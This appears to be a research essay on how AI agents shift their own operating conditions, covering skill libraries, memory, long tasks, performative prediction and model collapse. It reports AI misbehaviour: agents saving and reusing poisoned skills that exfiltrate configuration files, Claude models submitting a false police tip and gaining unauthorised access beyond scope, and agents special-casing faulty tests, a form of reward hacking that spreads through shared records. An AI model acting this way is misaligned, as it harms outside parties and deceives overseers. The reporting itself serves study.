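*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed such damage from one task to the next. It tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for saving skills, which are written procedures that the agent can reuse. Each combination went through 18 tasks, in alternating blocks of malicious and harmless ones, and then three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skill library carried over between tasks. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in the new session. For example, a user might ask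 an agent to add a step that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save the result as the standard setup. A later user who asks only for the standard setup then gets that step too.

Most of the harm depended on malicious tasks written by an attacker. When harmless tasks replaced them, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This need not conflict with the finding that an agent grew less safe through ordinary software repair, because that experiment measured responses to harmful requests, whereas Mao and colleagues' new session contained only harmless ones.

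Saving skills also raised the success rate on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, so an acceptance test that measured only task completion would have approved most of them. A skill library can be unsafe even when no harm is observed. One method wrote broad, unsafe skills for the OpenClaw agent, but the agent retrieved none of them in later tasks, and harm in the new session stayed at zero. Different tasks might have led the agent to use those skills.

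In tests on OpenClaw, checking skills both when the agent saved them and when it retrieved them cut the rate of harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, but also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version designed to preserve the useful steps did better overall, with a 5.3% rate of harm and 52.0% of harmless tasks completed.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo et al., 2026) planted misleading entries in agents' memories and ran three rounds of related tasks, storing each response for the next round. On question answering, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe responses 84% of the time in the first round and 81% in the third, so storing its responses did not add to the harm from the planted entries. On tasks that used tools, the rate rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When simulated users also praised risky shortcuts, it rose from 73.5% to 94.0%.

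An affordance can also improve safety. Safety instructions reduced another model's third-round rate on question answering from 76.9% to 45.4%, and adding a tool for correcting its memory reduced the rate further, to 16.7%. On tasks with tools, the same combination reduced the rate only from 83.1% to 70.0%.

### Claude on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude models acted on real websites and servers in ways the company did not intend. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In some cases a model submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and in others it accessed data despite a restriction.

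Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. It submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them almost 12 weeks later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*).

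According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found to be minimal. It notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House, began changing its training and cut live web access for internal evaluations.

The police tip is evidence about the effects of live web access rather than self-modification, because people set the task and gave the model the connection. A random web page can belong to almost anyone, so live access put the model in a situation its developers had not meant to test, and the test affected an outside institution.

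A collection of reported incidents can't show how often they happen, but one evaluation gives a rate under unusual conditions. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%).

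### When the average falls because the system does more

A new affordance can make a system look worse by letting it attempt work that it used to refuse. Suppose developers send the coding agent 1,000 requests a month, and 400 of them need the customer database. The incumbent has no connection, so it declines those 400. It attempts the other 600 and completes 420. The candidate has the connection and attempts everything:

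| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| The 600 requests both attempt | 420 completed (70%) | 432 completed (72%) |
| The 400 that need the database | All declined | 120 completed (30%) |
| Success rate per attempt | 70% | 55.2% |
| Share of all 1,000 requests completed | 42% | 55.2% |

The candidate does better on both kinds of request, but its success rate per attempt is almost 15 percentage points lower. The two rates are averages over different sets of tasks, 600 for the incumbent and 1,000 for the candidate, so the difference between them doesn't show which version is better.

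The choice of task set also determines whether there is a shift term at all. If $D$ is the mix of requests the agent attempts, the measured gain is 0.02, the shift term is 0.552 − 0.72 = −0.168, and the "true gain" is −0.148. If $D$ is the mix of requests the agent receives, there is no shift, and the gain is 0.552 − 0.42 = 0.132.

The company should compare what happens to the same 1,000 requests under each version, including those the incumbent declines. A declined request counts as zero only if nobody else would have done the work. If a person would have handled it, the fair comparison is between the agent's result and that person's, including the cost of each.

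The comparison also depends on how much harm a failed attempt does. If a completed request is worth 1, a decline 0 and a faulty patch $-c$, the incumbent's monthly total is $420 - 180c$ and the candidate's is $552 - 448c$, so the candidate is better only if $c$ is below about 0.49. If $c$ is higher, the candidate should keep declining database requests.

In other cases, an agent should decline. The coding agent that refused fewer requests for harmful code after three rounds of practice also attempted more tasks, and a score that penalized every refusal would have counted this as an improvement.

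Requests that nobody would have sent to the incumbent are not on any list common to both systems. The company can still compare a month with the tool to a month without it by adding up the value of the work done in each and subtracting the harm. To do this, it must judge what the developers would otherwise have done with their time, which success rates don't measure.

### Trying a tool in a sandbox

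Developers can often get the missing evidence without exposing anyone to the new tool. They can test it in a sandbox, a closed environment that is usually a copy of part of the real one. The company could connect its agent to a database of invented customers and write 100 requests that require the database. The candidate then generates its own records, so the company doesn't need records from the incumbent, which had no chance to produce them.

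Some new affordances can be tested in a sandbox before real use. A calculator needs little more than that, and for code that runs on a closed machine, the sandbox can be a nearly exact copy of the real environment. Many mistakes with live websites would also show up on copies of them.

But a sandbox contains only what its builders thought to include. A copy of the police site would have revealed that the model was willing to submit a false tip, but nobody thought to make one. Invented customers don't have the contradictory records that real ones accumulate over years, and invented requests reflect what testers expect developers to want. A staged release can reveal some of what developers actually want, but it tests the model on real people's work.

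A persistent memory is hard to test in this way because its contents depend on months of use. If a test finds a problem, blocking the bad action may not remove its source. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* observes that controls on actions usually leave in place the memory or workflow that led to those actions.

Sandboxes can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as severe. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic later checked recent evaluations run inside its own sandbox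 software and found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources. Models had used various configuration mistakes, but had not compromised any outside system by doing so.

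## Longer tasks and errors that build on earlier errors

An agent can reach unfamiliar situations just by working for longer, even without new tools or permissions. Suppose the company's coding agent has always stopped after 50 steps, where a step is one action such as opening a file or running a test, and the company raises the limit to 1,000. The tools, the code and the incoming bugs stay the same. But at step 600, the agent is working in a project that it has partly rewritten, and most of the text it reads before choosing an action is a record of its own earlier actions. The old logs contain nothing like this because every run ended by step 50.

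The later situations may be easier or harder. By step 600 the agent may know the project well and have had time to undo a bad fix. But it may also have misread an error message at step 30 and based all its later work on that mistake.

### If errors were independent

In the simplest model of a long task, the agent gets each step right with the same probability $p$, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the task. The probability of finishing $t$ steps is then $p^t$. With 99.9% success per step, the agent finishes about 90% of 100-step tasks and 37% of 1,000-step tasks.

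Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the length $H_s$ at which the success rate falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Near perfection, a small gain per step makes a large difference to length:

| Success per step | 10-step tasks finished | 500-step tasks finished | Length finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
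| 99.9% | 99.0% | 60.6% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 95.1% | 6,931 steps |

The second improvement, like the first, multiplies by ten the task length that the AI can finish half the time. But it adds less than one percentage point to the success rate on 10-step tasks, so progress seems to be coming to an end when measured on those tasks alone.

Independent errors involve no distribution shift. If $U$ is the success rate per step, it is the same at step 900 as at step 9, so the shift term is 0. Long tasks fail more often only because they have more steps. The company could therefore forecast long runs from short ones, though not very precisely. If the agent makes 10 mistakes in 10,000 test steps, its true error rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%. It would finish 62% of 1,000-step tasks at the lower rate and 16% at the higher rate.

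### Copying an expert

Errors do more damage if each one makes the next more likely. The classic analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. A program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver trains mostly on views from the middle of the road, because good drivers stay there. If it drifts towards the verge, it gets views that weren't in the recordings, so it steers worse and drifts further.

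Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. A task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ does the task. Suppose that, in the situations the expert $\pi^*$ meets, the learner departs from the expert's choice with average probability $\epsilon$. Then

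$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 10. The learner has at most a 10% chance of ever leaving the expert's path ($T\epsilon = 0.1$), and leaving it adds at most 100 to the cost, or 1 per step. The extra cost reaches 10 only if all the mistakes fall on the first step and the learner never recovers. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the task, the limit is about 5.

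The bound can be divided the same way as the true gain, with the expert as incumbent and the learner as candidate. A test on the expert's situations could reveal an extra cost of at most 0.1, which is 100 steps times a 0.001 chance of error in each. The other 9.9 belongs to the shift term because it comes from situations that only the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues do not divide the bound this way, but the division follows from their definitions.

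This kind of growth does occur in simple cases. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using each prediction as the input to the next. With the same error rate and length, his formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the program always received the correct previous value.

The outlook is much better if the learner has a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself. If $\epsilon$ is now the error rate there, the bound becomes

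$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When $u = 1$, the extra cost is at most 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure.

This hundredfold gain does not come from better training alone. An error rate of 0.001 is harder to achieve in the messy situations that follow a mistake than on the expert's path. The figure of 0.1 also assumes that the expert could recover from the mistake. If the wrong action deletes the only copy of a database, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound goes back up to 10. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training.

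### Training on the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for "Dataset Aggregation"), gets its training data from the learner's own runs:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a policy to copy it.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

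After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. The expert can also take some of the actions in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one policy meets the linear bound, apart from a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected. In experiments, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

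DAgger runs a policy to see how it performs in situations missing from the expert's recordings, rather than predicting this from the recordings, and then trains the policy on the result. This is a form of re-testing. The company could do something similar by stopping its agent at step 300 of many practice runs and having a developer show it what to do next. This takes a developer's time, but the company doesn't have to release the agent or wait for users to change their habits.

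### Language models that read their own output

A language model is also an imitation learner in its first stage of training. It learns to continue text that people have written, but when it writes a long answer, it has to continue text that it wrote itself.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although it could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into chunks. The model summarised each chunk, then summarised groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary remained. During training, an earlier model wrote the lower-level summaries. The newly trained model then had to read its own lower-level summaries, which differed from the ones it had trained on.

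Wu and colleagues identify this as auto-induced distributional shift and report that it was more severe later in a book and especially at higher levels of summary, though they did not measure it systematically. They also noticed that more training on the lowest level generally improved the ratings of summaries one level up. This may be a case of helpful shift, because better summaries of chunks give the next level better material. But the same model wrote both levels, so it may just have become better at summarising.

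A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 chunks of each book, and on the summary that combined them, could also summarise entire books. It probably helped that the task was nearly the same at every level. The finished summaries were plausible but often left out important details.

Sinha and colleagues measured the effect of a model's own errors directly. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one of the words and added its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

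Accuracy per turn therefore fell as the task went on. This measure counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the fall doesn't merely reflect earlier mistakes carried forward. Models were almost perfect over long runs when they only looked up words or only added pairs of numbers. The decline came from doing both while keeping a running total.

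The model likely did worse either because it had more text to read or because that text contained its own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with over 200 billion weights were almost perfect when every earlier answer was correct. But they too became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose.

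This is good evidence that a system's own output can lower its later performance while its tools and surroundings stay fixed. Since the researchers chose the error rates, it doesn't show how often models reach such rates on their own. Sinha and colleagues also looked at annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, and judged that a similar pattern appeared in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. On WebShop, for example, one agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These are manual judgements about failed runs, and an agent can get stuck in a loop for other reasons.

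Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may avoid the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern in the text, and the software removes their reasoning from earlier turns before each new turn. Asking models to check their previous answers worked less well, because the checks used up space and introduced new errors. Showing models only the most recent turns also helped, but that suits only tasks in which the older turns don't matter.

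A coding agent is less likely to recover from its earlier errors. It may learn to disregard a wrong statement it made at step 30, but a faulty edit from step 30 is still in the code at step 600.

A short test can miss this problem. Suppose an agent errs on 0.1% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% of steps after that. In 50-step tests, it errs on about 0.2% of steps on average, because most runs end before anything goes wrong. In 1,000-step tasks, it errs on about 1.9% of steps, or 19 times per task. Now suppose a second agent is identical, except that after a mistake it has a 10% chance at each step of noticing and repairing the damage, which returns its error rate to 0.1%. It makes only about 1.5 mistakes per 1,000-step task on average. An acceptance test of short, clean tasks would hardly distinguish between the two agents.

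### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and the task's length is the typical time taken by those who succeed. METR then runs each model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers.

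Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR had added longer tasks because its older set had become too easy, and it considered measurements above 16 hours on the older set unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

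The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

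Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rises steadily with length after that. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Recent growth has all been in the harder range, which makes it more impressive.

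These time horizons don't measure compounding error directly, because their unit is human time. An agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person, partly because it takes fewer actions, so a 27-hour task may involve fewer steps than its length suggests. A horizon can also grow because a model knows more or plans better, even if it is no better at recovering from mistakes.

METR's figures suggest that GPT-5 could do some tasks and not others, and that random slips were not its main problem. Its time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded six times in a row on only 1.6% of tasks and failed six times in a row on another 1.6%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long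 Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps. The GPT-5 figures qualify that suggestion, but they don't rule out compounding error, because GPT-5 may have made the same early mistake on every run of some tasks, with the same consequences.

### Whether the growth counts against the shift argument

The growth in task horizons looks like a strong objection to the argument that self-induced shift slows improvement. Developers have probably trained and tested each generation of models mostly on shorter tasks than people later gave them. If unfamiliar situations late in a task were a serious barrier, models should have kept failing at long tasks, but the horizon has been growing tenfold per year.

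The objection shows that performance on long tasks can be improved, at least for software tasks with checkable answers. Sinha and colleagues' results also suggest that it can. In a test that gave the models many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six numbers when it answered directly, while GPT-5, using reasoning, could add up 2,176.

The growth in horizons doesn't refute the separate claim that short tests predict long performance badly. METR learned that models could complete day-long tasks by testing them on tasks of that length, so its figures can't show that re-testing at the new length was unnecessary. Short tests miss errors that build up later, but they can also make real progress look negligible, as the 10-step tasks do in the table above.

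So developers can keep extending the horizon, in training as well as in testing, even if they can't forecast the result of each extension. Like DAgger, reinforcement learning trains a model on the situations its own actions lead to, but it uses an automatic score instead of an expert's advice. If recovering from a mistake leads to a better score, training makes recovery more likely. This parallel with DAgger is an inference, but it is consistent with where progress has been fastest. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful.

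Agents do worse on work inside AI companies than on METR's test, which is easier. OpenAI tested its coding agents on the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs trained models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's results greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than such estimates predicted. Neither set of figures is enough to determine how much AI speeds up research overall. METR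 examined that question at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Naam's ratios depend on his own reconstruction, which converts scores on a general index of AI ability into time horizons. If they are roughly right, success on self-contained tasks is a poor guide to success on a company's everyday work. But everyday work differs from METR's tasks in more than length. It depends on background knowledge, often involves other people, and may include tasks that nobody could complete as stated. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work. The gap therefore can't show how much of the difficulty comes from errors that build on one another.

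This kind of shift happens within a single run, which matters for the pace of self-improvement. The company can find out what its agent does at step 600 by running it for 600 steps on a copy of the project. That costs more than a 50-step test, but it takes only hours and doesn't require any developer to change what they send. Testing an agent that negotiates with a supplier for a month takes longer, because the agent has to wait for the supplier's replies.

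## Changes that alter the environment, the data or the test

A supplier who negotiates with the company's agent every month will also learn from it. If the agent always accepts the third offer, the supplier will soon make the first two worse, and last month's negotiations will be a poor guide to the next ones. This shift can happen even if the agent gets no new tools or longer tasks, because the supplier adapts to the agent's behavior.

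People respond this way to systems much simpler than AI agents. *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows* (Conger, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) cites a case in Colombia, where people misreported data to game a poverty score that determined who received government assistance.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a mathematical theory of this feedback. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank expects a loan applicant to default, it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

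Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ for the mix of cases that results from using the model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its loss, a measure of its error on case $z$. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases it brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

This corresponds to $U(\text{new}, D(\text{new}))$, except that lower is better. Developers rarely know $D$, so they usually respond to a shift by retraining. They collect the cases that the current model brings about, fit the best model to those cases, put it into use, and start again:

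$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Suppose the model predicts a single number, its loss is the squared error, and the outcomes average 1 plus $e$ times the last prediction. The best fit to the latest outcomes is their average, so each new prediction is $\theta_{t+1} = 1 + e\,\theta_t$. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining gives:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
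|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e = 0.5$ | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| $e = 1.2$ | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 7.44 | 25.96 |

With $e = 0.5$, the prediction's distance from 2 halves every round. A prediction of 2 produces outcomes that average 2, so retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. With $e = 1.2$, the stable prediction is −5, but each round of retraining moves the prediction further from it.

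Their theorem gives the general condition for settling down. It uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes: $W_1(D(\theta), D(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert$. Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change.
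- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. In the one-number example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2 and $\varepsilon$ equals $e$, so the condition is $e < 1$. Convergence slows as $e$ approaches 1. The distance to the stable model takes 7 rounds to fall to 1% of its starting value when $e = 0.5$, and 44 when $e = 0.9$.

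If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app predicts a jam there and fill it when the app predicts it will be clear. Each retraining then reverses the last prediction, so the predictions never converge.

### Why a stable model can be a poor one

A stable model is the best fit to the data it brings about, but a different model might have a lower error on the data that it would bring about itself. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. In one version, a signal $X$ is +1 or −1, the coin lands heads with probability $0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2\theta X$, and the model predicts $0.5 + \theta X$. Retraining settles at $\theta = 0.25$, where the predictions are exactly right and the average squared error is 0.1875. The lowest possible error is 0.1833, at $\theta = 1/3$. That model gives heads an 83% chance when $X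 = 1$, although the true chance is 77%. Its more extreme predictions make the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than their inaccuracy adds.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable model and the lowest-error model are close when the loss is strongly convex and the data depend only weakly on the model. But low error doesn't guarantee a good result for the people involved. Suppose a borrower has a 10% chance of default at the normal interest rate and a 25% chance at the high one, and the bank charges the high rate whenever it predicts more than 15%. Predictions of 10% and 25% would then both be correct, and retraining would leave either in place, though the borrower is much better off with the first. The theorem's guarantee of a single stable model doesn't apply here because the bank's response jumps at 15%.

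A coding agent could get stuck in the same way. If it handles long files badly, developers stop sending them, so retraining on its recent work gives it no practice with long files.

Measuring only averages can miss other harm. Conger and colleagues model users who respond both to an algorithm and to one another. They prove that retraining reaches a steady state whether the users' aims match the algorithm's or conflict with them. In their simulations, however, retraining against users with conflicting aims polarised the population. A population can split into two groups in this way without any change in its average.

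### Where the theorem's assumptions fail for AI agents

The theorem doesn't cover language models, because the loss of a neural network isn't convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can converge without convexity, under slightly different assumptions about how the data respond to the model. The assumption that the data change gradually is harder to replace. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the data often change abruptly in practice, because people act once a prediction crosses a threshold. For example, developers may ignore an agent until it seems reliable enough, then send it all their bugs within a week.

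The theorem also needs a measure of how different two models are, and there is no obvious one for comparing an agent that has a database connection with one that doesn't. Sengupta describes a system that freezes the model and adjusts only a short list of numbers that control which written strategy the agent follows, so the distance between two versions is easy to calculate. Edits to the scaffold are still all-or-nothing, so the system estimates their effects from results in deployment.

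The theory also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same mix of cases. But developers who have learned to send long files may keep doing so for a while after the company restores the old agent. Retraining also needs samples from the whole new mix, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) argues that decision-makers often can't get them. For example, a bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

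For these reasons, developers can't use the theorem to predict whether a series of agent versions will converge. It is more useful as a guide to what they should measure, which is how much the incoming work changes in response to a given change to the agent.

### When learners gain by changing their inputs

The exaggerating model in the coin example lowers its error partly by changing the coin. To find out when learning algorithms exploit such gains, Krueger and colleagues began with two "unit tests", tasks simple enough that a learner should find any gain its training rewards.

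In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but lowers the error later. In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. By cooperating, it loses half a point now but gains one point in the next round. The algorithm is set to count only the current reward, so the intended behavior is to defect.

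Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended, but adding population-based training changed the results. This method runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, learners often gave up present performance to improve their later inputs. Their own training didn't reward this, but learners that happened to do it scored higher at the next comparison, so the method copied them.

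This behaviour also arose without selection from a population. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. When an agent that mostly repeats its moves cooperates, it has usually cooperated on the previous move too, so the algorithm attributes the reward for the previous move to the current one.

The researchers proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment. A learner that improves its surroundings then leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes next. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near-ordinary levels in both unit tests, though cooperation still reached 20% in small populations with selection after every step.

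It didn't work in their simulation of a news service, where showing an article increases a user's interest in similar ones, and users who like the top article come back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed the audience and its interests faster. The audience usually narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training caused more shift in recommenders with over 60% accuracy and less in those below that level. The researchers built the users' responses into the simulation, so it can't show how strongly real audiences react, but it suggests that better learners may be more likely to exploit such responses.

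Population-based training resembles an acceptance test on live work, since both keep the versions that perform best in use. This comparison is an inference, but it suggests that a live test can favour a candidate that makes its own work easier. The test score includes the shift term, which is the effect of the candidate's influence on the work it receives. For example, a coding agent could raise its success rate by being so tedious to work with on hard bugs that developers stop sending them.

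### Training on a model's own output

A system's output can also become training data for its successor. If the coding agent writes most of the company's code and the next model trains on that code, the agent's habits will carry over.

Sengupta summarises research on such loops. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that a model trained only on earlier models' output collapses, as rare cases disappear and the output becomes less varied. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that the error stays bounded over any number of rounds if each round adds synthetic data to the existing data instead of replacing it.

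A small calculation shows why. Take $n$ real documents, some of which contain a certain turn of phrase. A model learns the exact share that do and writes $n$ new documents, each containing the phrase with that probability. Let $V$ be the chance that one of two randomly chosen documents has the phrase and the other doesn't, which is a simple measure of variety. If each batch replaces the last, the expected variety after $t$ rounds is

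$$V_t = V_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

With 100 documents per batch, 63% of the variety has gone after 100 rounds. If each batch joins a growing pool instead, it makes up a smaller and smaller share of the total, and

$$V_t = V_0\prod_{m=2}^{t+1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n m^2}\right) > V_0\left(1 - \frac{0.65}{n}\right)$$

The total loss is then below 0.65%, even after a million rounds.

This model makes only random errors. Suppose instead that it always uses the phrase 10% less often than the phrase appears in its training data. With replacement, the phrase almost disappears within 100 rounds. With accumulation, it keeps about two-thirds of its original frequency over the same period, but continues to decline. If half of every training set is new real data, the frequency instead settles at 91% of the original.

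A 2025 theorem by Fu and colleagues, which Sengupta also cites, limits the total shift when a constant share $\alpha$ of the data is real. After $t$ rounds, the limit is proportional to

$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^t}{\alpha}$$

When a tenth of the data is real, the limit never exceeds ten times its value after one round. As the share of real data approaches zero, the limit becomes proportional to the number of rounds.

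Sengupta's 2026 design anchors preference learning to real data. Its reported runs didn't train the model's weights, so they don't test whether the anchor would prevent collapse when the weights are trained.

Model collapse is a weak reason to expect self-improvement to stall, because a developer can keep the original data and add new real examples. The developer also has to test rare cases separately, since if they make up 1% of a benchmark, a model that fails all of them loses at most one percentage point.

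### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can change one another's behaviour without training, because they read one another's work. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

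When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this increase to one line telling teams that the system would accept any submission that passed the tests they could see. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

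The number of cheats in the record mattered less than whether there were any. These are the shares of agents that cheated in an experiment that varied the number:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The models may rank differently in other experiments. Vaid cites another from 2026 in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

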